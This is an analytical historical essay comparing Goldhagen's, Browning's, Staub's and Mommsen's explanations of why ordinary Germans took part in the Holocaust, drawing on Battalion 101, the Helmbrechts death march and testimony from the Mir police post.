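Peer pressure is harder to rule out. In Richard Kamber's summary, Goldhagen allows that motives such as peer pressure and careerism might explain executioners who merely did their duty, but thinks they do not explain those who did more.

One policeman told investigators that there were always enough volunteers for the firing squads, and that at Józefów so many came forward that some had to stay behind. Volunteers were not acting under orders, and a man could keep his comrades' respect without being among the first to come forward. But the claim about Józefów fits poorly with other testimony that officers there assigned whole companies to the shooting. Later squads were often small, so a steady supply of volunteers shows only that a fair number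 of the men were willing.

The men's zeal is clearest in the searches for Jews in hiding. A reluctant policeman could often have searched carelessly without anyone knowing, yet Goldhagen describes men who tapped every wall. Members of the battalion also hung photographs of their operations on a wall, where anyone could order copies. One man bought prints, including some of events he had not taken part in. Orders and pressure from comrades might explain why men went to the killing sites, but not why they wanted souvenirs.

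Goldhagen's case is strongest on cruelty. A former guard at one of the Lublin labour camps said that prisoners were beaten every day, even though they were supposed to be doing useful work. By contrast, the medical staff who murdered disabled Germans did not torture them. Goldhagen infers that the cruelty depended on what the killers thought of their victims. He also cites the memoirist Oskar Pinkus, who saw young German soldiers arrive in the Polish town of Łosice in 1940. They were courteous until they learned that most of the townspeople were Jews. Then they dropped the polite form of address, made people polish their boots and clubbed anyone who was slow to tip his hat. This happened before the extermination began, so neither orders to kill nor the habit of killing can explain it.

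However, hatred explains whom the soldiers chose to torment better than why they enjoyed it. Goldhagen grants in a footnote, which Library of Social Science reproduces, that antisemitism does not explain "people's capacity for cruelty in the first place".

### The march from Helmbrechts

Helmbrechts was a small concentration camp for women in Bavaria. On 13 April 1945, with the war nearly over, its guards set out with their prisoners on a three-week march. On the second day, according to Goldhagen, one of Himmler's adjutants reached the column, assembled the guards and told them to stop killing Jews, get rid of their clubs and treat the prisoners well, but they went on beating and killing. By Goldhagen's figures, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women. Half the guards were women, and their leader later admitted that all of them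 beat the Jewish prisoners with rods.

The case suits Goldhagen's argument because many of the usual explanations do not fit it. The guards had orders not to kill, they could expect no promotion from a state about to collapse, and they treated two groups of prisoners on the same road quite differently.

Yad Vashem's *We saw the same thing every day*, an exhibition based on survivors' testimony and trial records, confirms much of this. It records 577 Jewish prisoners, some 590 others and 47 guards. The guards shot ten women on the first day and at least five on the second. That evening an SS messenger brought the order to stop shooting and release the prisoners, but the commander, Alois Dörr, ignored it. The killing continued to the end. On 5 May three guards forced 22 women to run up a mountain and shot 19 of them.

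But the exhibition also records that most of the non-Jewish women left the march early. On 17 April the column reached the camp at Zwodau, where Dörr received orders to leave behind all of them except 25 Germans. Goldhagen's figures therefore compare three weeks of deaths among the Jewish women with only a few days for most of the others. This makes the contrast a good deal weaker than 275 deaths against none would suggest. Some contrast remains, because the guards were already shooting Jewish women in those first days, and all 25 Germans walked to the end and went free.

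The Jewish women were also in far worse condition from the start. Most had walked for weeks from camps farther east, and 44 of them died at Helmbrechts itself. Many of the prisoners the guards shot could no longer keep up, so the weaker group would have lost more people even if the guards had hated both groups equally. But the guards were partly responsible for that weakness. Before the march, Dörr gave spare clothing only to the non-Jewish prisoners, and on the road the guards stopped villagers from feeding the starving women.

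According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, ten to twelve women on the march died each day of hunger and fatigue, while the guards shot or beat to death another four to eight. The Flossenbürg Memorial puts the total number of deaths at around 200. Goldhagen's 275 must include many women who starved. The guards were responsible for those deaths too, but letting a prisoner starve is weaker evidence of a guard's motives than shooting her against orders.

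How far the guards defied authority is also uncertain, because Dörr, who was in charge of them, had brushed the order aside. According to the memorial, he did nothing to stop them from mistreating and murdering prisoners. In practice they had permission to kill, but permission is much weaker than pressure, and they kept killing Jewish women until the last day of the march. For these 47 people, at least, the march is hard to explain without hatred or contempt for Jews.

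### Whether peer pressure requires approval

Goldhagen's more general objection to Browning's explanation is that peer pressure pushes a man towards whatever his comrades favour. If most of the policemen had thought shooting Jews was a crime, the pressure would have been against shooting, and the men who shot would have had to fear the others' contempt. He asks his readers to imagine how strong the pressure not to shoot hospital patients and infants at Józefów would have been among men who opposed the killing. A group can therefore press its members to kill only if most of them already approve. Peer pressure might then explain why a reluctant minority went along, but not why the majority approved.

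This is a good argument, but a group can pressure its members to share a job that none of them likes. Soldiers despise a man who dodges latrine duty even though they dislike the duty themselves. The pressure Browning describes was largely of this kind, since a man who stepped out left the killing to the others.

Goldhagen also assumes that the men knew what the others thought. A policeman who privately objected, and saw nearly everyone else stand still after Trapp's offer, could easily have concluded that he was alone. By standing still himself, he gave the man beside him the same impression. Goldhagen's objection is therefore weak for the first massacre, at Józefów, where the men had only moments to decide. It is considerably stronger for the later massacres, because the men lived and drank together over the following sixteen months and had every chance to learn one another's views. If most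 of them had been appalled, one would expect more and more of them to have withdrawn.

In his reply to his critics, Goldhagen goes further and says that none of the battalion's men ever mentions peer pressure. Even if none used the phrase, one described such pressure when he told investigators that he had stayed in the ranks at Józefów for fear of looking like a coward. Goldhagen makes a stronger point when he notes that many perpetrators did not serve in close-knit units.

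He also maintains, too strongly, that if a man wants to do something, his wish explains the act and the incentives around him are irrelevant. PBS's *Worse Than War*, an excerpt from a later book by Goldhagen, describes an executioner who approved of the killing but refused to kill, and whom the SS treated with understanding. The case helps Goldhagen by showing that a refuser might share the killers' beliefs. But it also shows that a man could approve of the killing and still be unable to do it, so something besides belief must separate the approving men who shot from those who did not.

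### The part of the state

Goldhagen does not think antisemitism alone led to genocide. One of his examples is a June 1933 lecture by the Protestant theologian Gerhard Kittel, who considered four ways of dealing with the Jews: extermination, a Jewish state in Palestine, assimilation and separation as "guests". Kittel rejected extermination because pogroms had not worked, and chose separation. For Goldhagen, this shows that a respectable scholar could already publicly discuss killing the Jews, but could not yet imagine a government organising it.

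The Nazi state did what Kittel could not imagine when it made extermination a policy, set up the institutions to carry it out and conquered the territory where most of Europe's Jews lived. Without such a regime, Goldhagen writes, German antisemitism would have stayed relatively dormant, and antisemitism in other countries could produce riots but not genocide. He therefore denies that the Holocaust had a single cause. He had written in the book that "a monocausal explanation does suffice" for the motive of most perpetrators, but there he was explaining only their willingness to kill.

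The distinction is hard to maintain. Goldhagen says that Hitler's moral authority was crucial for the leap to genocide, which the vast majority of Germans would never have contemplated on their own. If so, authority helped turn a wish to be rid of the Jews into a willingness to kill them, which makes it part of the motive as well as the opportunity. Kamber adds that Goldhagen does not explain how the killers kept believing in a demonic enemy when their own experience should have shaken that belief.

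### From one battalion to a nation

Goldhagen compares drawing conclusions about the German people from the killers to opinion polling. He says that anyone who has a representative sample must generalise from it.

Goldhagen's figures for Battalion 101 cover 550 men who served in it during the killing. Of these, 179, or 32.5 percent, belonged to the Nazi Party, compared with "over 20 percent" of adult German men. Goldhagen calls this not much above average, although it is about 50 percent higher. Among the 291 men whose occupations he could classify, 35 percent were workers, compared with 55 percent of Germans generally. Browning gives a higher share of workers, but his figure covers only the rank and file. The battalion was also all male and mostly from one city, but Browning, like Goldhagen, accepts its men as ordinary Germans.

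The comparison with polling would be flawed even with better figures, because pollsters question people separately, whereas these policemen had the same officers and watched one another act. If they influenced each other at all, we learn much less from 500 men in one battalion than from 500 men drawn from all over Germany. Goldhagen can reply that he also studied other battalions, camps and marches, and that at least 100,000 Germans were perpetrators. According to the essay that Yad Vashem published, Goldhagen's own method requires anyone who rejects his sample to offer a better one.

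If the sample were perfectly representative, other Germans in the same units, under the same officers, would have killed at about the same rate. Browning could accept this and still attribute the killing to the situation. To conclude that most Germans thought the killing right, Goldhagen also needs the premise that the killers killed because they thought it right. All his claims about the nation depend on this premise, and no sampling method can establish it. He also can't prove it by citing how common antisemitism was in Germany if the killers are part of his evidence for how common it was. And a sample from 1942 would not show what Germans had believed before Hitler, because by then they had lived under dictatorship for nine years.

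The premise therefore has to rest on what the killers did and said. Goldhagen has ample evidence that some of them were eager and cruel, and many survivors told him that the Germans they met, with some exceptions, killed with hatred and joy. To draw a conclusion about the whole nation, he needs this to be true of most perpetrators, including the policemen about whom the files record only that they were there.

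## Staub's case: groups learn to kill by steps

Browning and Goldhagen both concentrate on the policemen's motives at the time of the shootings. In *The roots of evil*, the psychologist Ervin Staub (1989) examined what happens before a group starts killing. He argued that groups become able to kill by first doing lesser harm, because each harmful act changes the people who commit it and the people who watch. He called this progression the continuum of destruction.

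Staub was a Jewish child in Budapest in 1944 and survived in a house under Swedish protection. But as a psychologist, he came to study group violence through research on kindness. He and his colleagues got children to teach younger ones or make toys for poor children in hospital. Afterwards, these children helped others more than children who had done similar activities that benefited nobody. Staub reasoned that if people learn to be helpful by helping, they might also learn cruelty by harming others.

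### From hard times to an enemy

The sequence usually starts with what Staub calls difficult life conditions, such as economic collapse, political violence, war or very rapid social change. People lose income, and these conditions also frustrate their needs to feel safe, think well of themselves, belong somewhere and understand what is happening to them, all at once.

Blaming somebody for a bad economy is much easier than repairing it, which is slow and which most people can do little about. Scapegoating gives people an explanation for the trouble, frees them from responsibility for it and connects them with others who blame the same group. An ideology that promises a better world also gives them hope, but it becomes destructive once its followers see a group as an obstacle to that world.

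Whether a society turns on a scapegoat depends a good deal on its culture. Staub gives particular weight to a long history of devaluing one group, because it gives people in trouble a ready target. Strong respect for authority makes people more likely to let a leader direct them and less likely to object when he attacks somebody. The danger is also greater when a society tolerates little disagreement, or when its people combine a sense of superiority with hidden self-doubt. No single condition is enough. Staub claims only that together they make it probable that one group will turn against another, and that further steps will follow the first.

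Staub (2012) later widened the model in *The Roots and Prevention of Genocide and Related Mass Violence*, treating conflict between groups as a separate starting point. Hutus and Tutsis in Rwanda had a long history of real conflict, whereas the Jews of Germany were a peaceful minority who threatened the country only in the minds of the Nazis. He also gave more attention to past suffering, since a people that has suffered may attack others in what it believes is self-defence. These additions make the model fit more cases, but they also make it harder to think of a troubled country that it would not fit.

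### How harm changes the people who do it

Staub (2003), in *Steps Along a Continuum of Destruction*, called this kind of step-by-step change one of the most important roots of extreme violence. Most people think of themselves as decent, and the change begins when a person hurts somebody for no good reason and finds it hard to go on thinking so. He can admit that he did wrong, or he can decide that the victim deserved it. Deciding that the victim deserved it makes it easier to hurt the same victim again, and somewhat more severely.

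People who have hurt nobody often think in the same way. Psychologists call this just-world thinking, the assumption that people generally get what they deserve. In experiments, many people who saw a student receive electric shocks came to think less of the student, though a minority blamed the experimenter instead. Observers do not devalue a victim whose innocence has been clearly established. But as Staub points out, nobody can prove a whole people innocent of evil intentions, least of all in a climate of prejudice.

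Harmful acts also change how people see themselves. We judge what sort of person we are partly from what we have done, especially if nobody forced us to do it. Householders who had agreed to put up a small campaign sign were later more willing to put a large one on their lawn. In experiments, people who gave someone electric shocks for wrong answers tended to make the shocks stronger over time, even when nobody had asked them to.

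The laboratory evidence that hurting people lowers one's opinion of them is fairly limited. In one study, participants who criticised a learner's answers formed a worse opinion of the learner than participants who praised them. Staub himself notes that the study had no neutral comparison group, so praise may have raised opinions as much as criticism lowered them. The experiments also involved lawn signs and scolding, which are far less serious than murder.

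Staub's closest real example comes from the Greek military dictatorship. The men who became its torturers first stood guard outside the cells. Then they watched torture and helped to beat prisoners, and only those who performed well went on to torture people themselves. Their superiors had planned these steps as training, so the case is good evidence that gradual exposure works when somebody wants to produce torturers, but weaker evidence that groups drift towards cruelty on their own.

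Norms shift as more people take part. In Nazi Germany, a person who stayed friends with a Jew risked being labeled a "friend of the Jews", so people had to justify ordinary decency. Governments also create offices and armed units to deal with the victims. They can then carry out the next measure just by instructing people who already do this work. The perpetrators grow more committed to their ideology, partly because giving it up would mean facing what they have done for it. Leaders become more committed too, since people who try to persuade others tend to persuade themselves.

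Some perpetrators eventually reach what Staub calls a reversal of morality, in which killing becomes a duty. According to testimony at Nuremberg, someone asked a Nazi involved in the killing at the Bełżec extermination camp whether it would be more prudent to burn the bodies than bury them. He answered that they should also bury bronze tablets recording who had had the courage for the task.

### Why bystanders are part of the process

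A bystander is a person, group or state that knows of the harm and is neither perpetrator nor victim. Perpetrators tend to take bystanders' silence for agreement. In Staub's account, Hitler concluded from the weak response at home and abroad that the whole world wanted what only he dared to do.

Staying silent also changes bystanders. Staub (2000), in *Preventing Genocide*, argues that people who watch intense suffering and do nothing find it hard to keep caring about the victims. They distance themselves, and many come to believe that the perpetrators have reasons for what they do. A few eventually join in. In a video from Facing History & Ourselves' *On the Roots of Good and Evil*, he suggests that bystanders often stay passive because the persecution advances in fairly small steps, and a new law or government office may not seem like the moment to take a stand.

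This is why Staub wants opposition to come early. At the start the perpetrators are not yet firmly committed and may still doubt that they are right. Bystanders have not yet talked themselves into accepting the persecution, and they risk little by speaking up. If one person objects, others find it easier to do the same. A few years later the perpetrators have committed themselves, the institutions are running and an objector may be risking his life. People also tend to finish what they have begun. Staub therefore hopes foreign governments can stop a persecution in its early stages by condemning it or withholding aid, and he keeps military force as a last resort.

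### Germany from 1933 to 1941

Staub's most detailed case is Germany, which had the starting conditions. Germans had lost a war and signed a humiliating peace, and inflation had wiped out their savings. By 1932 the Depression had put 7.5 million people out of work, and nearly a third of the population lived on public support. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. He had played down his attacks on Jews in the last election campaigns, which Staub takes as a sign that many potential supporters were not ready for such attacks.

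The Nazis organised a boycott of Jewish shops on 1 April 1933. Six days later, a new law began the dismissal of Jewish civil servants. The early decrees exempted men who had fought in the First World War. Hilberg thought the exemptions might have been a reward for loyalty, but Staub suspects that the Nazis and the public also needed time to get used to persecution.

Many Germans took part in the persecution of Jews. Firms dismissed Jewish employees on their own initiative, and others bought Jewish businesses cheaply. Some employers stopped paying Jews for holidays before any law required it, and the courts upheld this on the ground that Jews had no "inner tie" to their work. Everyone who gained in this way now had a motive to believe that Jews deserved what was happening to them.

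In September 1935 the Nuremberg laws banned marriage and sexual relations between Jews and other Germans. As the two groups saw less of each other, fewer Germans had any experience that might contradict the propaganda. Laws in the late 1930s forbade Jews to own businesses. In November 1938 a young Jew, Herschel Grynszpan, shot a German diplomat in Paris, and the Nazis responded with a nationwide pogrom.

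The regime presented each of these measures as a reprisal. According to a Yad Vashem essay, it called the boycott an answer to hostile propaganda abroad. Its excuse for the Nuremberg laws was that an American judge had released people who had torn a swastika flag from a German ship in New York. This fits Staub's account well, because people who think they are hitting back do not have to look for a justification afterwards.

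The first victims of organised mass killing were disabled and mentally ill Germans. In 1920 a lawyer and a psychiatrist had published an influential book in favour of destroying "life unworthy of life". Under the Nazis, doctors chose the victims from questionnaires, sometimes filling out hundreds in a few hours, and killed them with drugs, starvation and eventually gas. Relatives and churchmen protested, and in August 1941 the bishop of Münster attacked the killings from his pulpit. The regime then officially ended the programme, which Staub estimates had killed 70,000 to 100,000 people, but doctors went on killing children by starvation and drugs. The death camps in Poland later used the programme's gassing methods and a minority of its staff.

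By then German units were already shooting Jews in large numbers in the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in June 1941, eight years after the boycott. Staub puts the number of people killed by shooting and in gas vans at about one and a half million.

Staub shows a few individuals going through the same steps. Some members of the Berlin Psychoanalytic Institute stayed on after 1933, accepted the dismissal of their Jewish colleagues, and began to adapt their theories to Nazi ideology. Some later took part in killing disabled people, and even in the extermination of the Jews. Staub concedes that the analysts who stayed may already have been more sympathetic to the Nazis.

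The same difficulty affects the whole German sequence. The measures would have grown steadily worse if each step made the next one possible, but they would have followed much the same course if a leader had wanted the worst from the beginning and went only as fast as he safely could. Staub quotes Hitler telling impatient followers in 1937 that he always went to the limit of risk but never beyond it. The model is more convincing about the millions of Germans who had no such goal in 1933 than about Hitler, who did.

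The protests against killing the disabled are also a problem for Staub, because they had some effect despite coming very late. He replies that the regime had not prepared the public by gradually mistreating the disabled, as it had with the Jews. That may be right, but the disabled also had relatives all over Germany who were not outcasts.

### Mommsen's cumulative radicalization

The German historian Hans Mommsen used a related idea, "cumulative radicalization", to describe how the Nazi state's policies kept getting more extreme. Kershaw (1995), in *The concept of “cumulative radicalisation”*, describes this as a build-up of forces inside the regime that pushed one another into ever more radical measures.

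In the Jerusalem interview *Prof. Hans Mommsen*, Mommsen (1997) attributed much of this to how the regime made decisions. Nazi leaders had no regular forum for settling disputes. Hitler last convened his cabinet in February 1938, according to Yad Vashem, and he often avoided taking sides. Rival officials could each cite some order of his, and they competed to carry out what they took to be his wishes. The party's radicals had lost most of their influence over policy in other fields, but they could still persecute Jews because no powerful interest opposed them and Hitler protected them from punishment.

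In Mommsen's account, several of these rivalries contributed to the pogrom of November 1938. Party members in Vienna had just taken over about 8,000 Jewish businesses, and party branches elsewhere were short of money and wanted to do the same. Hermann Göring, who ran the economic plan, wanted foreign currency for raw materials, while Himmler and his deputy Reinhard Heydrich wanted Jews to emigrate. The Gestapo had also just tried and failed to push some 16,000 Polish Jews over the border, and the regime was looking for a way to make up for its loss of face.

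The regime also created many of the emergencies it then responded to. Until about 1939 it tried to force the Jews to leave, but each conquest brought more Jews under German rule. Officials packed them into ghettos, and conditions in the Łódź ghetto then encouraged proposals to kill those who could not work. Mommsen sees no clear plan before 1941 to kill all the Jews.

Busch, in *Demonic Transitions*, lists Staub's continuum of destruction and Mommsen's cumulative radicalization as descriptions of the same process. The two ideas overlap, but they differ on where the change mainly happens. Staub sees it mostly in people, who come to think differently about the victims and themselves. Mommsen places it largely in the relations between offices, where an official might propose a harsher measure simply to outdo a rival, without hating Jews any more than he had the year before. Mommsen's account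 therefore helps to explain why the policy got worse, while Staub's helps to explain why people carried it out.

They also disagree about the German public. Staub concludes that most Germans came to find the killing of the Jews acceptable and that many found it desirable. Mommsen says that Hitler knew the extermination was extremely unpopular and avoided any personal association with it. Staub's evidence on this point is weak. In a footnote he describes a discussion with about twenty elderly Germans in Trier in 1987, but he asked them only about the persecution that preceded the extermination.

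### What should be true if Staub is right

If Staub is right, the timing of an order matters a great deal. On his account, most of the men of Battalion 101 would have balked in 1933 at an order they carried out in 1942, even with the same comrades. Goldhagen has less reason to expect this difference, because he thinks most Germans already held the necessary beliefs before Hitler came to power. Group pressure alone would not produce the difference either, though Browning also allows for the effects of years of propaganda and war.

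Staub would also expect much of the killers' contempt to develop after they had done harm. Men who had just taken part in a massacre should think worse of Jews than they had the week before. This change should last, so that a man who has been changed by killing remains willing to kill when he is alone or moves to another unit, where someone who killed only because his comrades were watching would be expected to stop.

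The later history of Battalion 101 fits Staub's argument, since men who had been sickened at Józefów volunteered for other shootings within months. That first massacre fits it less well, because most of the men had probably never attacked a Jew before that morning. Their preparation would have to consist of nine years of watching persecution, going along with it and perhaps profiting from it. Staub had also written that armies were unlikely to use average conscripts for mass killing, because officers would pick the men best suited to it, but three years later Browning described a battalion of conscripts whom nobody had picked for the task.

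### Persecutions that stopped short

A more serious objection is that Staub chose only cases that ended in mass killing. *The roots of evil* examines the Holocaust, the Armenian genocide, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and the "disappearances" in Argentina, where the military killed at least 9,000 people. Staub picked these four because they differ so much, hoping that whatever they had in common would be important.

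Suppose a hundred governments pass laws against a minority and three of them later murder it. Anyone who studied only those three would find such laws every time, though the laws were followed by murder in just 3 percent of cases. To learn whether the laws raised the risk, we would also need to know how often governments without them commit mass murder. Hindsight makes it easy to overstate the connection. The University of Oregon's *Intent and “Function” in the Making of Anti-Jewish Laws in Nazi Germany* observes that the Holocaust soon came to look inevitable after 1945. A dismissal notice from 1933 now looks like a step towards Auschwitz because we know what followed.

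Staub says that leaders had a choice in all of his cases, and he does not claim that the early steps had to end in killing. He also briefly asks why some other countries took a different course. Towards the end of the 1800s, for example, French Jews could have appeared to be in just as much danger as German Jews. Staub explains the difference by the deeper roots of antisemitism in Germany, where medieval persecution had been especially cruel, and by France's revolutionary tradition of individual rights. Russia had intense antisemitism, a despotic government and terrible conditions near the end of the First World War. He says the Soviet leaders there had an ideology in which the wealthy were the enemy, and that it eventually led to millions of deaths.

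These explanations are plausible, but he worked them out after he knew the results. An observer in 1900 would have had trouble measuring how deeply rooted antisemitism was in France and Germany. The Russian case also shows that the model is hard to refute, because a country that spares the expected victims but kills others still counts as support for it.

South Africa is a better test, because under apartheid it had racial contempt, discriminatory laws, special institutions and state violence for decades. In 1989 Staub warned that boycotts might make genocide there more likely if they damaged the economy and changed nothing else. Apartheid ended a few years later without a genocide. Staub has since partly credited sanctions and the people who fought the system from within, and if he is right, opposition can stop a persecution even after decades. But white South Africans also depended on black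 labour, and perhaps many persecutions stop escalating once the rulers have what they want.

It can be hard even to tell whether a persecution has stopped. Turkish forces and mobs killed at least 200,000 Armenians in the 1890s, and the genocide began in 1915. Staub treats the massacres and the genocide as one progression with a break in it. If a break can last twenty years, almost any persecution that seems to have ended may only have paused.

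Comparing many countries avoids some of these problems. Staub cites a 2003 study by the political scientist Barbara Harff, which related conditions in many societies to later mass violence. She found that earlier mass killing made genocide more likely, while poverty did not. This supports the last part of the continuum, where people who have already killed go on to kill more. It is much weaker evidence about how often boycotts and dismissals lead to a first massacre. And a government that has killed once may do so again simply because the same rulers still face the same enemies.

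## What the German evidence decides between Browning and Goldhagen

Browning and Goldhagen agree that a great many ordinary Germans took part in murdering Jews, and that they did so largely by choice. Browning said so in the 1996 debate he published with Goldhagen and colleagues, and added that neither finding was new. According to a review essay in The New York Review of Books, later research has mostly confirmed and extended such findings, and no serious scholar has denied that ordinary German men became mass killers.

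Browning and Goldhagen disagree about what the killers believed and how much their beliefs explain. Goldhagen claims that almost all the killers saw Jews as a deadly danger, and that this belief was a sufficient motive to kill once the state had decided on extermination and put these men in a position to carry it out. Browning thinks that the killers' attitudes varied, and that many of them needed more than their beliefs to make them kill.

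A modest number of reluctant killers would refute the claim of uniformity. The claim that antisemitism was sufficient is much harder to test, because every man in Battalion 101 had comrades, officers and a war around him as well as his own beliefs about Jews. To separate these causes, historians have to look for cases in which one was missing or at least different.

### Whose word to take

Much of the disagreement is about which testimony to use. In an appendix on method, Goldhagen says he discounted every self-excusing statement by a perpetrator unless another source corroborated it. He argues that accepting such statements without corroboration would be like writing a history of American crime from what criminals told the police and the courts.

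Historians have reason to doubt perpetrators' accounts of their own motives. Mann (2012), in *Nazis, II*, notes that men accused of war crimes nearly always said they had been frightened, had followed orders or had been small cogs. None admitted to enjoying the killing, and few admitted even to discussing it with colleagues. If all these accounts were true, the Nazi killing units would have contained hardly any Nazis.

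Browning replies that Goldhagen's rule, which excludes self-excusing testimony unless it is corroborated, determines the answer in advance. A policeman who felt sick, or who was relieved to get guard duty, usually had no witness to what he felt, so the rule excludes his account. It keeps admissions of enthusiasm because they harm the men who make them. The remaining testimony would therefore look much the same whether 10 or 60 out of 100 killers had been reluctant.

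Browning's best example is the policeman who fled from his firing squad at Józefów and sat alone in the woods. When investigators questioned him in November 1964, he insisted that he remembered only a few minor deportations. Two days later he came back uninvited and described the shooting. He first said that he could no longer aim accurately, then corrected himself and said that he had missed his fourth victim on purpose. He told the investigators that he had returned to unburden his conscience.

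Coming forward was against the man's own interests, because his denial was already on file and his new statement placed him at a massacre with a rifle in his hands. However, nobody can check his claim that he missed on purpose, which is the only detail in his favour. Browning accepts statements like this if they are unusually detailed and other testimony shows that such things sometimes happened. That rule is sensible, but it relies heavily on the historian's judgement of what sounds true, and a vivid story can still be false.

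Goldhagen's selection of sources has also been criticized. Kwiet reports in *"Hitler's Willing Executioners" and "Ordinary Germans"* that the historians Ruth Bettina Birn and Volker Rieß checked Goldhagen's archival sources at Ludwigsburg and found that he had chosen and used them arbitrarily. Goldhagen replied in an article called *The Fictions of Ruth Bettina Birn*.

Some of the testimony Goldhagen relies on is nevertheless very strong. A member of one police battalion said it had never occurred to him that the orders could be unjust, because he had believed the propaganda that all Jews were criminals and subhumans. Under German law such an admission could only hurt him, so it is hard to doubt. But it is evidence of only one man's beliefs, and Goldhagen's argument depends on nearly all the perpetrators having thought the same way.

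### A witness inside a police post

Jewish survivors who had worked among German policemen had no motive to excuse them. One of them wrote to Browning after reading *Ordinary Men*. At fifteen he had carried water and polished boots for the police in the town of Auschwitz, and he remembered several who he thought could not hurt a fly. Two had been willing to forge papers so that he could go to Germany as a Polish worker. But he left in March 1941, and neither he nor Browning knew whether these policemen later killed anyone.

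Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at the German police post in Mir, a small town in Belorussia. The thirteen Germans there were middle-aged reservists, much like the men of Battalion 101. From the winter of 1941–42, they led local auxiliaries in murdering the Jews of the surrounding countryside. They helped destroy the Mir ghetto in August 1942 and then hunted Jews who had escaped.

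Rufeisen told his biographer, Nechama Tec, that three of the thirteen stayed away from every expedition against Jews. Nobody bothered them about their absence or even mentioned it. The second in command, by contrast, was an enthusiastic sadist. Rufeisen had the impression that the policemen regarded fighting partisans as proper soldiering, but killing Jews as something dirty that was better not discussed.

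Three refusers out of thirteen at Mir is 23 percent, slightly more than the 10 to 20 percent Browning guessed for Battalion 101. Goldhagen complained that Browning had no evidence for this guess. The Mir figure hardly provides any, since one fewer refuser would have made it 15 percent. More importantly, a witness with no reason to flatter these men lived among them for months and found that they differed. Goldhagen's own book includes similar testimony from a Jewish survivor of the Helmbrechts march, who recalled that some of the older guards were mostly good-natured and did not beat the prisoners.

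The claim of uniformity therefore fails even if we ignore what the perpetrators said about themselves. The evidence against sufficiency is weaker. Rufeisen could see who went on the expeditions but could only guess at what the men felt, and a man may find a job dirty and still think it necessary. Ten men went even though they could see that three of their colleagues stayed behind without penalty.

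### Other victims

Goldhagen says these Germans would not have killed the Danish people or the inhabitants of Munich if ordered to. Nobody gave Battalion 101 such an order. The closest case in its history is the reprisal at the Polish village of Niezdów.

In January 1943 a group of the reservists were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Polish attackers had shot a German policeman. They hurried to Niezdów and found that nearly everyone except the oldest inhabitants had fled. While they were there, they learned that the policeman was only wounded. They shot all the old people they had found, twelve to fifteen people, mostly women, then burned down the village and went back to the cinema.

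Goldhagen does not mention the events at Niezdów, although he trusts the witness to them on other matters. He contrasts the policemen's ruthlessness towards Jews with Major Trapp's tears over the Poles shot on his orders at Talcyn, but Trapp had also wept at Józefów, where the victims were Jews.

Still, Niezdów is a poor substitute for a Danish village, because the Nazis taught contempt for Poles too and the men thought they were avenging a comrade. Browning therefore adds cases in which Germans killed people for whom they had no long-standing racial hatred. In 1943 the German army massacred Italian prisoners who had been its allies only days earlier, and German soldiers killed men, women and children in the Greek village of Komeno. Germans urging harsh reprisals in Italy reminded the troops of the Allied bombs falling on women and children at home. Trapp had used the same argument at Józefów,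 so its appeal evidently did not depend on the victims being Jews.

These cases show that Germans could massacre civilians without eliminationist antisemitism. But they were all wartime killings limited in time or place, and none was an attempt to find and kill every member of a people. When the regime set out to destroy other whole groups, such as the disabled, it gave an ideological reason for that as well, and there is no case of Germans attempting a total extermination without one.

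### Killers who had not grown up in Germany

The fourteen Luxembourgers in Battalion 101 had the same officers, orders and comrades as the Germans but a different upbringing, which Browning calls an unusual opportunity for a "controlled experiment". A German witness said they were present at every later action because they were in their early twenties and well trained, and their captain usually left the older men behind.

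That explanation also weakens the comparison, since a proper experiment would have changed only the men's upbringing. The Luxembourgers were half the age of most of the reservists and served a foreign power that had annexed their country, and nobody recorded what they thought of Jews. The witness was not entirely reliable either. He called them career policemen, but the two who published memoirs say they had been volunteers in Luxembourg's army.

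Jean Heinen writes in his memoir that his group suffered no casualties until mid-1943, although the battalion had been in numerous actions by then. Browning infers that these early actions cannot have involved serious fighting with partisans. Heinen describes how Luxembourgers pretended that their machine guns had jammed to avoid drawing enemy fire, but he does not say what the actions were. He adds that when the survivors met after the war, they no longer talked about Poland, except at most to mention the vodka.

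If the Luxembourgers in this battalion killed as the Germans did, a man did not need a German upbringing to become a killer there. But upbringing could still have influenced the Germans, who might have killed from hatred while the Luxembourgers killed for other reasons.

Far more non-Germans served in police forces under German command in eastern Europe. Tomasz Frydel's *Ordinary Men?* (2019) summarises the research on them. Martin Dean found that the auxiliaries in Belorussia and Ukraine had very diverse motives and that most resembled Browning's policemen. In the Kharkov region of Ukraine, Yuri Radchenko found that only a minority killed from ideological conviction. Many of the rest went over to the Soviet side in 1943, once Germany was clearly losing.

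Frydel studied the Polish "Blue Police" through about thirty postwar investigations and trials. He argues that these policemen acted under pressure from the Germans, the Polish underground and the local population, and that their situation explains their actions better than hatred of Jews does. Jan Grabowski, who studied the same force, concludes that antisemitic hatred was their main motive and that greed, opportunism and fear were secondary. Their disagreement repeats the one between Browning and Goldhagen, and Frydel acknowledges the same difficulty in relying on testimony from men who were defending themselves in court.

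Goldhagen recommends studying both the beliefs and the circumstances of the east European auxiliaries, but he thinks belief alone is enough to explain why most of the Germans killed. The auxiliaries lived under occupation and so faced pressures that Germans did not. But comrades, careers and drink were as much a part of life in Battalion 101 as in any Ukrainian police post, and it is hard to see why they should help to explain one group of killers but not the other.

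### How many of the killers were committed Nazis

The sociologist Michael Mann tried to settle the matter by collecting the biographies of 1,581 presumed German war criminals. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *'Ordinary' Mass Murderers?*, he found that they clustered towards the "real Nazi" end of the spectrum. About a tenth seemed fairly ordinary, mainly women, Sudeten Germans, and ethnic Germans abroad who joined only after the German army had arrived. Most of the others had some earlier Nazi record, and the proportion rose with rank. Of the men whose prewar records he could find, a third had taken part in serious violence or stood out as fanatics.

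Mann thought even Battalion 101 was a little out of the ordinary. He puts Party membership there at 38 percent, twice the level among German men of the time. Browning's lower figure of 25 percent covers only a sample of the rank and file. Mann also points out that of the 13 men he counts as convicted of war crimes, 10 belonged to the Party. That high proportion partly reflects rank, because the courts convicted several officers and sergeants, and most men of those ranks were Party members, whatever they had done in Poland.

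Mann's whole sample of presumed war criminals probably contains too many committed Nazis, because prosecutors could identify a notorious Nazi more easily than an obscure reservist. His result may well hold anyway, but its exact size is doubtful.

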